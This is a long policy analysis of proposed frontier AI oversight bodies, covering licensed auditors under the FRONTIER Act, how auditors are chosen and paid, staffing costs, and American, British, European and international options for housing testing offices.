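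Donors can still influence an agency when their money passes through a foundation. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health cancelled a $100 million trial of moderate drinking after finding that its staff had sought funding for it from alcohol companies. Those companies had pledged about two-thirds of the cost through the agency's foundation. A NIST Foundation would need a rule barring CAISI's testers from fundraising, and preferably another barring AI developers from paying for work on their own models.

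Compulsory fees are safer than gifts because a company can't withdraw them after a bad test result. They still leave room for bargaining, as the FDA's fee negotiations every five years show. The best protection is to set the fee in advance and collect it from every large developer, regardless of the test results.

### How licensed auditors would work

*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, argues for leaving detailed checks to federally licensed private bodies, called independent verification organisations, which it describes as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* similarly argues that government can't keep pace with AI and that companies can't be trusted to assess their own work. Fathom has an interest in the success of independent verification because it promotes the idea, but the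 problem it describes is real.

The discussion draft set out the main steps, and the U.S. House of Representatives bill filled in most of the deadlines:

1. The Commerce Department writes the licensing rules within 180 days.
2. An organisation applies for a licence. It must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan covering its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep its methods current.
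3. Each developer above the threshold hires a licensed auditor and gives it access to staff, systems and unredacted records.
4. At least every six months, the auditor reports on whether the developer's precautions are adequate and recommends changes. It sends the report to the government and the developer at the same time.
5. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will respond. The auditor then has seven days to judge whether that is enough.
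6. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government its own account and publishes a summary with a redacted copy.

Sending the report to both sides at once is a good safeguard, because the developer can't negotiate a softer version first. The audits would also cover models that a company uses only internally, which existing agencies have little reason to examine. An auditor with that access might have seen the warning that OpenAI missed in May.

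The bill changed the draft in several ways that affect how much government would have to do:

| | Discussion draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who licenses auditors | CAISSI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Who must hire a licensed auditor | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Only "very large" developers |
| Deadline for hiring one | One year after the law passes | One year after the government licenses an auditor with room for clients |

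The draft's deadline, as described in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, could have arrived before any qualified auditor existed. The new deadline avoids that problem, but the first audit report could take a long time to arrive. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the rules would be due by the end of June. If the first licence followed at the end of 2027, developers would have until the end of 2028 to hire an auditor, and the first report might not arrive until mid-2029.

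Developers below the top level would have a lighter duty. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety plans, but the auditor wouldn't need a licence. The auditor and developer couldn't have a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee couldn't depend on the result.

It's unclear what happens when a developer ignores its auditor. Transformer noted that the discussion draft required companies to have an auditor but not to follow its recommendations. The FRONTIER Act doesn't itself require developers to follow recommendations on ordinary weaknesses either, but it orders the Commerce Department to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. An auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the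 Secretary could then restrict the model. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that the law itself should require developers to act on audits, because courts have become sceptical of agencies that read extra powers into broad instructions.

Congress had done little with the bill by the autumn. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026) announced it on 23 July with three sponsors from each party, and *US HB9925* (LegiScan, 2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. None of the 11 AI bills that House committees approved over the summer had reached the floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). OpenAI has endorsed the bill's independent audits, according to *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent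 audits of AI models* (CBS News). Its support suggests it doesn't expect the cost to be a burden, which fits the estimates above.

### Who chooses the auditor

Illinois has passed a law requiring audits of large AI developers, with the developer paying the auditor. Bullock, writing about Illinois, thinks this will make audits increasingly lax unless government intervenes, since auditors compete for clients and the easiest way to win one is to cause less trouble. The law requires "generally accepted" standards, which hardly exist yet for frontier AI, and gives no agency explicit power to write them. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that Illinois has no licensing system for auditors, and that Virginia has only ordered a study of one.

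Federally licensing auditors would help, because the government could revoke their licences. The FRONTIER Act requires it to do so if models that an auditor approved turn out not to be adequately safe, unless the auditor had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. This gives auditors a strong reason to record their doubts, but it may also encourage them to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make their reports harder to use.

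The bill weakens another incentive by protecting licensed auditors from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. A victim could sue only over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is reasonable, since no small non-profit could insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster. But Congress could have capped the damages for careless work instead, which would have kept a financial reason for auditors to be careful.

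The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards. Developers that opted in would pay fees to finance the system, and the clearinghouse, rather than the developer, would choose the auditor for each audit. An auditor would then have no reason to please a developer in order to get the next contract.

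A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, provides good evidence for this kind of arrangement. Factories there used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors routinely reported levels just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The economists randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories instead. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed rate, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The assigned auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories they checked cut their pollution.

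Repeat checks would be harder in AI because measuring smoke from a chimney is much easier than judging whether a model is safe. The experiment also changed several things at once, so assigning auditors without the other changes may not work as well. Even so, the experiment suggests that Congress should worry about how auditors are paid at least as much as about their qualifications.

The clearinghouse's main weakness is that developers could stay out. Careful companies would join to show they have nothing to hide, while careless ones would keep choosing their own auditors. Congress could fix this by having the FRONTIER Act require the audits and the clearinghouse assign the auditors. The Federation of American Scientists warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more political influence. Its clearinghouse would be a federal body, so a White House that wanted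 lenient audits might try to influence the assignments.

### Private testing capacity today

Assigning auditors neutrally requires several qualified ones to choose from, and there are few. METR and Redwood Research, which examined OpenAI's July incident, are among the best known. Commercial firms can also build tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale AI, which makes training data and tests for AI, released a chemistry benchmark called DualChem on 28 October. It is the first benchmark released under a research agreement Scale AI signed with CAISSI in February 2025.

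DualChem has 600 chemistry questions that could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model reached 67%. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

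CAISSI and Scale divided the work sensibly. CAISSI chose chemistry as the subject and contributed its knowledge of the risks, while Scale supplied people who could build a test. Scale kept the questions private so that developers couldn't train models on them. But the first benchmark came 20 months after the partnership was announced, so private partners are not always quick.

Independent auditors will be hard to find. Meta, for example, bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025. Under the FRONTIER Act, an applicant for a licence would have to prove its independence from the AI industry, and it is difficult to see how Scale could do that. The firms with the most experience of frontier models usually got it by working for the companies that make them.

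If five very large developers each needed an audit team of 20, auditors would have to find 100 specialists, about as many as AISI's technical staff. At $500,000 each, a plausible annual cost for a private employer, the teams would cost $50 million a year. The developers could easily afford that, and auditors could hire foreigners and pay more than federal scales allow. But many of the recruits would probably come from AISI, CAISI and the AI Office, so private auditing could worsen the public bodies' hiring problems before any new specialists were trained.

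### Lessons from aviation and accounting

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long relied on manufacturers' employees to do much of its certification work. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all the work itself.

It also contributed to the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control program pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing had made the program more powerful during development, and FAA engineers did not fully understand the change. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had about 45 staff for some 1,500 company employees who did work on the agency's behalf. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA a larger role in approving those employees and banned managers from putting undue pressure on them.

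Licensed AI auditors would be better placed than Boeing's staff because they would work for an organisation separate from the developer. Late changes would still pose the same danger, since developers keep altering a model and its safeguards after the first tests. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by requiring a new report within seven days when an auditor decides that an earlier finding no longer holds. That works only if developers tell auditors about changes, so the government would need to spot-check that they do.

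Accounting is a closer comparison, because listed companies hire outside firms to audit them. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid enormous debts, and Enron collapsed the next year. Congress then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors, and restricted what else they could sell to the companies they audit. A similar restriction would be useful in AI, where an evaluator might also want to sell a developer training data or security advice.

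The accounting board had a budget of about $400 million in 2025, paid for by charges on listed companies and brokers. Its inspectors still judged that 46% of the audits they examined in 2023, and 39% in 2024, lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion in at least one respect. The board picks many audits because they look risky, so the average audit is probably better. But AI auditors are only starting to write the kind of standards accountants have had for generations, so a government would be very optimistic to license them and then simply trust their reports.

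An auditor is also hard to punish when there are few others. Arthur Andersen's collapse left four large accounting firms. When prosecutors settled with KPMG over illegal tax shelters in 2005 instead of charging it, many observers thought the prosecutors were afraid of losing another firm. If two organisations audited every leading AI developer, a regulator would hesitate to revoke either one's licence. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Government Accountability Office would at least warn Congress of the problem in a yearly report on the auditing market.

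An audit also depends on what the company writes down. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The FRONTIER Act would make developers and auditors keep each assessment and its supporting material for at least five years. That would help, but an auditor investigating an incident would also want the alerts and messages from the weeks before it, and a company can't later produce logs of decisions it never recorded.

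### What government would still have to do

Private auditing would move most of the routine work, and its cost, to the companies. Public staff would still have to write the rules, judge applications, read the reports, settle disputes over what a company may redact, and check whether the auditors are right. An official who has never tested a frontier model would struggle to check the auditors' work. Bullock argues that the federal government should start building expertise early, because it can't do so in days or even months once a crisis arrives.

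This is a rough estimate of the staff government would need. Five developers would produce at least ten audit reports a year. If two specialists spent a month on each, reading them would take nearly two full-time staff. Licensing and rule-making might need another five. If government had one inspector for every ten private auditors, a much better ratio than the FAA had at Boeing, it would need ten more staff.

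| Public task | Staff | Yearly cost at $351,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Reading audit reports | 2 | $0.7 million |
| Licensing and rules | 5 | $1.8 million |
| Checking auditors' work | 10 | $3.5 million |
| Total | 17 | $6.0 million |

That total would take 60% of CAISSI's $10 million appropriation, and it excludes computers, secure rooms, incident reports and smaller developers' audits. The fees in the discussion draft could cover such costs, but the registration fee in the FRONTIER Act could not.

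CAISSI would keep some of its present work whatever Congress decided about auditors. The bill's thresholds would probably exclude Moonshot AI, and no client would pay a private auditor to test a Chinese open-weight model against its developer's wishes. Tests that use classified information about weapons also need public staff, or at least people with security clearance. A government that licensed private auditors and cut its own testers to save money would lose both kinds of test, along with the people best able to tell whether the auditors were doing their job.

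## What new AI oversight offices have been proposed?

Between September 2025 and November 2026, members of the US Congress put forward at least eight proposals for overseeing advanced AI. The most modest would establish CAISSI in law with $20 million a year and no power over anyone. The most ambitious would create a cabinet department that approves advanced models before release. None had become law by early December 2026. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027.

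### The American bills

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would change CAISSI least. The centre would stay in NIST and test models by voluntary agreement, with no power to make or enforce rules. It would gain a legal basis, a director within three months, a place in White House discussions of AI policy and the right to send findings directly to the National Security Council. That access might have helped in June, when CAISSI's tests seemed to have little influence on the decision to restrict Anthropic's models. The centre could also pay up to 15 technical experts as much as the vice president's official salary, roughly $290,000.

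The House Science Committee unanimously approved the AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026, Roll Call reported. The committee voted on 25 June, a week after the bill was introduced, according to the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft, would move CAISSI out of NIST and put it directly under the Commerce Secretary. The centre would license private auditors, receive developers' reports of serious incidents and refer violations to the Attorney General. The draft gives it 27 duties, including listing the occupations that need AI training. Its funding of $100 million a year is less generous than it looks beside the Institute for Progress's estimate of $84 million, because that estimate did not cover licensing auditors or reviewing incident reports.

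For three years, the draft would also override state laws on developing AI models. Transformer reports that this clause left the draft almost no chance of passing in the current Congress, so its sponsors tried to pass parts of it separately. The FRONTIER Act keeps the draft's plan for licensed auditors.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want the Energy Department to oversee advanced AI. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would have the department run a testing programme, and no company could release an advanced model until it met the programme's safety criteria, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The department would have 90 days to set up the programme. Developers that didn't comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according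 to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* adds that testers could ask for a model's code, weights and training data.

Two bills from July 2026 rely on security agencies. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would create an AI Risk Board in NIST and require developers to give the NSA access to each frontier model 21 days before release. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down, suspend or shut down a dangerous model, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

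In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Developers would have to submit plans before building an advanced model and get final approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). All development of advanced models would stop until the department had written its rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would also permanently ban superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for offenders. It defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which, read strictly, could cover models already on sale.

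The newest proposal is a bipartisan bill to create a board that would review cyber and AI matters. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on the bill in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* on 18 November, after a series of technology outages. The government had a similar board for cyber incidents until January 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members. Because an executive order had created that board, ending its work did not require a vote in Congress.

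The table is current as of early December 2026. A dash means the table has no figure or detail, though the bill may contain one.

| Proposal | Location | Main powers | Funding | Latest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | Compulsory tests before release | — | Referred to a Senate committee, September 2025 |
| Great American AI Act | Commerce Department, outside NIST | Licenses auditors, receives incident reports | $100 million a year authorised for 2027–2029, plus fees | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
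| AI Security and Innovation Act | NIST | Voluntary tests and standards | $20 million a year authorised for 2027–2032 | Approved by a House committee, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department, new under secretary | Licenses auditors, can restrict a model in an emergency | Registration fees only | In a House committee since July 2026 |
| Secure AI Development Act | Board in NIST, tests at the NSA | Access to models before release | None in the section that creates the board | Introduced July 2026 |
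| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Department | Emergency orders | — | Introduced July 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | New cabinet department | Approves plans and releases, enforces a ban | None in the sponsors' summary | Unveiled September 2026 |
| Cyber and AI review board | — | Reviews | — | Proposed November 2026 |

### Why an authorisation may yield no money

Even if Congress authorised $20 million a year for CAISSI, its spending bills could provide less or nothing. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the Great American AI Act as a plan to "appropriate" $100 million, but the draft only authorises the money. Another House bill, H.R. 8516, would set up the centre "subject to the availability of appropriations", according to the text on Bill Sponsor, so NIST would not have to create it if Congress provided no money.

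Congress can appropriate much less than it authorises. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation in fiscal 2024, and Congress appropriated about $9.1 billion. At the same ratio, CAISSI would get less than $12 million from an authorisation of $20 million, not much more than it has now.

According to Transformer, a House rule also prevents a committee's bill from authorising more for an agency than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, which is $20 million for CAISSI. The ceiling limits what other members may ask the appropriators to provide, so it doesn't measure what the centre needs.

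Accounts differ slightly on how the rule affected the AI Security and Innovation Act. Transformer's sources in the Science Committee discussions said the rule stopped larger sums before anyone formally introduced them, but Roll Call reported that Obernolte offered his $100 million amendment and then withdrew it. He may have raised it for discussion, knowing it could go no further. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but didn't want to "undermine future progress on the bill", which fits Transformer's explanation.

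The bill could make it harder to give CAISSI the $28 million that the White House requested for fiscal 2027. House rules generally bar spending bills from exceeding an authorisation, although the House often waives those rules. The Senate doesn't have to follow the House ceiling, so a Senate version of the bill would be the easiest place to raise the authorised amount.

The funding period doesn't match the centre's legal lifespan either. PRIA, a service that explains bills to households, adds up the six years of authorised funding to $120 million and notes that Congress would still have to appropriate it each year. But the centre's legal basis would expire five years after the bill became law. If the bill became law in January 2027, that expiry would come about eight months before the end of the last funded year.

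Members who want more money for CAISSI soon would do better to ask the appropriators. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, a supporter of the act describes doing this through the fiscal 2027 spending bills.

Sanders and Casar's bill would keep development paused until the new department was running, so the pause would continue if Congress failed to fund it. This would give AI companies a strong reason to lobby for their regulator's budget. Under the other proposals, a company that disliked oversight would benefit if its regulator were underfunded.

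### One office or several agencies

Senator Warner's bill divides oversight among existing agencies. NIST, the Commerce Secretary, CISA, the NSA and the Treasury would each appoint members to a new board, which would decide how to recognise dangerous abilities. The NSA would receive each model, including its weights. NIST would keep a public register of frontier models and tell the Attorney General about any developer that had not given the NSA access. The developer would then have seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over to the NSA before a case could begin. Fines would start at $100,000 a day.

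This arrangement uses each agency's strengths, such as the NSA's knowledge of how foreign states attack computer networks and the Justice Department's lawyers. But no agency would be responsible for the result. If the NSA found that a model could help attack a power station, it would send the developer voluntary security guidance. The developer could ignore the guidance and release the model on time, because it would have met its duty by providing access.

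A central office makes it easier to say who should have acted. It also keeps scarce specialists together. If the 22 or so people that CAISSI can afford were divided among five agencies, each would have four or five, too few to cover cyber, chemical and biological risks properly.

Sector agencies still know far more about medicines, banks and aircraft than a central AI office could learn. It is probably best to test models in one place and leave decisions about particular uses to those agencies. Each agency would need a couple of people who can understand a test report and request another. At $351,000 per person, two people in each of the 23 civilian agencies that GAO reviewed would cost about $16 million a year, compared with about $40 million for five.

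Some proposals would give an existing agency another task instead of creating a new office. According to Common Dreams, the Stop Rogue AI Act would direct NIST to publish voluntary guidance on using AI agents safely. This is quick to set up, but it adds work for NIST's laboratories, whose research budget the White House wants to cut.

### Commerce, Energy, a security agency or a commission

The main argument for housing the office in the Commerce Department is that CAISSI's staff already work there. Transformer writes that the centre is widely thought to have some of the best technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work at OpenAI. If five of its about 22 staff left because of a move to another department, the centre would lose nearly a quarter of its workforce. The drawback is that the department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict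 with telling a leading American company to delay a product.

Some members of the House Science Committee have discussed moving the centre to the departments of Energy, War or State, according to Transformer. Their more cautious bill would allow, but not require, the Commerce Secretary to study a move, and the study would cover only options within the Commerce Department. A secretary who wanted to keep the centre in NIST could choose not to carry out the study.

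The Department of Energy has the strongest technical case for overseeing AI. The U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 bill, noted that the department's 17 national laboratories employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers. The department also has classified computers for maintaining nuclear weapons. CAISI lacks such facilities and could not afford to build them. The bill, which never passed, proposed $2.4 billion a year for five years, according to AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act*, an entry in a database of AI laws. That figure is a poor guide to the cost of testing because it covered building AI as well as assessing its risks.

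The Energy Department also has a conflict of interest, because it has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies and uses AI in its own research. A department that depends on a company's product may hesitate to restrict it. Congress could get most of the benefit by letting CAISSI run secret tests on the Energy Department's machines without moving CAISSI's staff.

Security agencies have classified information about threats and can act quickly, but they rarely publish their findings. An office inside one would have trouble working with foreign testers or helping ordinary businesses choose a safe model. Under the Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security would have to notice a dangerous model before it could order a shutdown, but its cybersecurity agency, CISA, has lost more than a third of its staff, so the department would depend on warnings from developers and other agencies.

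An independent commission would be less subject to influence from the White House and the departments that promote AI. Senator Michael Bennet's Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023 proposed a five-member commission whose remit would have included AI. Members of such commissions serve fixed terms and normally come from both parties. That protection weakened when President Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025. Setting up a commission would also take longer than using an existing office. For the next few years, a duty to publish test results would probably protect CAISI's independence better than moving it to a new body.

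### Advice, access or approval

An office that only advises is the easiest to create, and companies may be more open with it. The AI Security and Innovation Act proposes a strong form of this approach. It would bar federal, state and local governments from using information that a developer shared with the centre to regulate the related activity. New York's DIGIT, for example, could not use that information against the developer.

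This clause could have mattered in June. A senior Commerce official said the order restricting Anthropic's models was based on CAISSI's evaluation. If the bill had been law and the evaluation had relied on information from Anthropic, the company could have argued that the order was illegal. Developers would share more under this rule, but it would limit how the government could use the information. The Great American AI Act contains almost the same clause, but also tells the centre to refer problems found in audits to the Attorney General. A developer's lawyers would surely point out the conflict. Congress could avoid it by protecting only information companies volunteer and letting enforcers use anything the law requires companies to report.

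An approval system gives the office real power and requires it to keep up with new releases. Suppose developers released 30 frontier models a year and each took ten people three weeks to test. The tests alone would occupy about 20 full-time staff, nearly as many as CAISSI's appropriation can pay for. If the office fell behind, companies would have to wait, and politicians would soon press it to approve models faster. Sanders and Casar's department would have to review developers' plans as well.

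Casar argues that letting companies set their own limits "is not how this works in any other industry". He is right about drugs and aircraft, but regulators in those industries had decades to develop tests that predict harm. AI testers still disagree about whether a model is dangerous if someone can get around its safeguards, so an office that had to approve or reject every model would often have to guess whether it was safe.

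Warner's bill falls between these two approaches because it requires access but not approval. It would give a public body the legal right to see unreleased models, which neither CAISI nor AISI has. The bill also needs an emergency power so that somebody can act on an alarming result, and it should cover near misses inside companies, which a test shortly before release would not reveal. An office with those powers would need fewer staff than a licensing agency and could do much more than CAISI can now.

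The White House is an obstacle to these proposals. Axios reported in June that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, and Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins the race for superintelligence "wins". He is therefore much more likely to sign a bill that grants no new powers.

### Annual or protected funding

Annual appropriations let Congress cut the budget of an office that performs badly or exceeds its role. But they also leave staff uncertain about their jobs every autumn and give companies a yearly chance to lobby against an office whose test results they dislike.

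Of the American proposals with published terms, the Great American AI Act would give its oversight centre, CAISSI, the strongest financial protection. Appropriated money would remain available until CAISSI spent it. CAISSI could also charge fees to large developers and licensed auditors, which would go into a separate Treasury account. Unlike most American agencies, it could spend those fees without another vote in Congress.

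The protection would take time to start, however. The centre would have to set its fees through formal rule-making, with a period for public comment. The fees could only recover costs it had already incurred, so it would need appropriated money first. The section would also expire after three years. A specialist who joined in the second year would have about a year of guaranteed work, which is a poor offer to someone with a permanent job at an AI company.

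Congress can weaken protected funding too. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, up to a legal limit, instead of from annual appropriations. In July 2025 Congress cut that limit by nearly half. The cut still required a new law, whereas a dispute over an ordinary budget can leave an agency short of money without a vote to cut its funding. If CAISSI were funded by both fees for routine supervision and appropriations for research, losing one would not close it.

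### Objections to a new office

Critics can reasonably complain about duplication. CAISSI's cyber tests already overlap with the classified process that the Treasury, the NSA and CISA are building. The AI Security and Innovation Act directs the centre to avoid unnecessary overlap with NIST's other AI work, but that clause does not mention the NSA. A new department would add to the overlap unless Congress took tasks away from existing agencies. Duplication is a weaker argument against putting CAISSI into law, because a law could settle which agency does what. Some duplication is also useful, as AISI's separate tests of GPT-6 Astra showed.

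Industry capture, in which an office comes to serve the companies it oversees, is a more serious risk. The AI Security and Innovation Act requires the centre to consult AI developers, but not independent researchers, before it publishes any standard. Warner's board would include experts affiliated with developers. Excluding them all would leave out many of the people who best understand frontier models, so his bill makes members disclose their financial ties and withdraw from decisions that would benefit their employers. Publishing evaluations would be a further safeguard, because outside researchers could spot weak tests, but the House bill lets the director decide whether to publish them.

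Small developers worry that rules a large company can absorb would ruin a start-up. A fine of $100,000 a day comes to $36.5 million a year, which Google could easily pay but which would put many young companies out of business. Warner's definition of a frontier model is based on what the model can do or could be modified to do, with no minimum revenue, so it could cover a small company or a university. The Great American AI Act imposes its heaviest duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

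Exempting developers below a revenue threshold protects start-ups but can leave a small laboratory's dangerous model untested. It makes more sense to base testing on what a model can do, and fees and fines on what its developer can afford. A start-up with a dangerous model would still have to give testers access, but wouldn't have to pay for the oversight office.

Rules can also become outdated quickly. The Great American AI Act would set a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in law. As training becomes more efficient, developers will build equally capable models below that threshold, and Congress would have to amend the law to cover them. The AI Security and Innovation Act instead gives the centre 180 days to define the systems it covers and lets it update the definition. This flexibility works well for voluntary tests, but courts may object if Congress leaves too much of a compulsory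 rule to an agency. A law with compulsory rules would therefore need to set out the risks and let the agency adjust the technical measure.

Delay could leave Congress writing rules in a hurry. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that perhaps nothing will happen for a while, until an alarming event creates sudden interest in strengthening CAISSI. In September, House Democrats asked the Speaker to postpone a recess until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). An office with experienced staff would help legislators choose sensible rules when they act.

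Political turnover is another reason to act early. Mahmood would give the State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats the same legal protection as CAISSI, and give both offices formal influence over other agencies. He is concerned about future Democratic administrations, but CAISSI would have benefited from that protection in 2026.

### A legal basis for AISI

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, said the government would make AI companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give AISI more independence from ministers. Two years later AISI was still part of his former department and had no legal powers. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, reintroduced a separate bill in March 2025 to create an AI Authority that would coordinate existing regulators, but the bill set no budget for it.

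Giving AISI a legal basis need not cost much, because the government has already planned AISI's main budget to 2030. Using new powers would cost more. If AISI hired 20 lawyers and investigators at £150,000 each, including overheads, it would spend £3 million a year, or 5% of its £60 million budget.

A right to test models before release would have strengthened AISI's position during the September dispute, but might not have ended the dispute. British law can set conditions for selling a model in the UK, but an American company under pressure from the White House could respond by releasing the model there later. The UK would then have to decide whether early testing was worth the delay.

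### A separate European agency

In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed an independent AI Office in its position on the AI Act. The office would have its own legal status and adequate funding, though the Parliament named no sum. The final law left supervision of general-purpose models with the Commission, so the AI Office became a department of the Commission.

An independent agency would help if the Commission hesitated to fine American companies during a trade dispute. It would do little to help recruitment, because EU agencies generally use the same staff rules as the Commission, including the citizenship requirement. It would also need its own administrators. Hiring one for every ten of the AI Office's 145 staff would add about 15 posts and cost €1.5–2.8 million a year at the Commission's rates.

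The better argument for an agency is that company fees could fund it. The European Medicines Agency gets most of its income from fees paid by drug companies, while the Commission has the final say on whether to authorise a drug. An AI agency could work the same way, with specialists testing models and the Commission deciding on penalties. But setting one up would take new legislation, and the AI Office needs to fill its vacancies before then.

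### An international body

In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed an international authority for superintelligence, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. They said it could inspect AI systems, require audits and track computing power, but they gave no budget. A United Nations advisory group considered such an agency in 2024 but did not recommend creating one yet. The UN has since set up a scientific panel on AI, which assesses evidence but has no inspectors.

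The IAEA's regular budget is more than €400 million a year, which member states pay according to an agreed scale. An AI inspectorate could be much smaller, because only a few companies build frontier models. It would need cooperation, above all from the United States and China, and funding can't secure that. Representative Ro Khanna called in September for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Trump told the UN the same week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

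Sanders and Casar's bill would require their new department to work with the State Department on international agreements. If countries agreed to inspections, they would need people who can examine a frontier model in a foreign laboratory and detect whether its developer has hidden something. Most of those people would have to come from AISI, CAISSI and similar institutes, which are already short of them.
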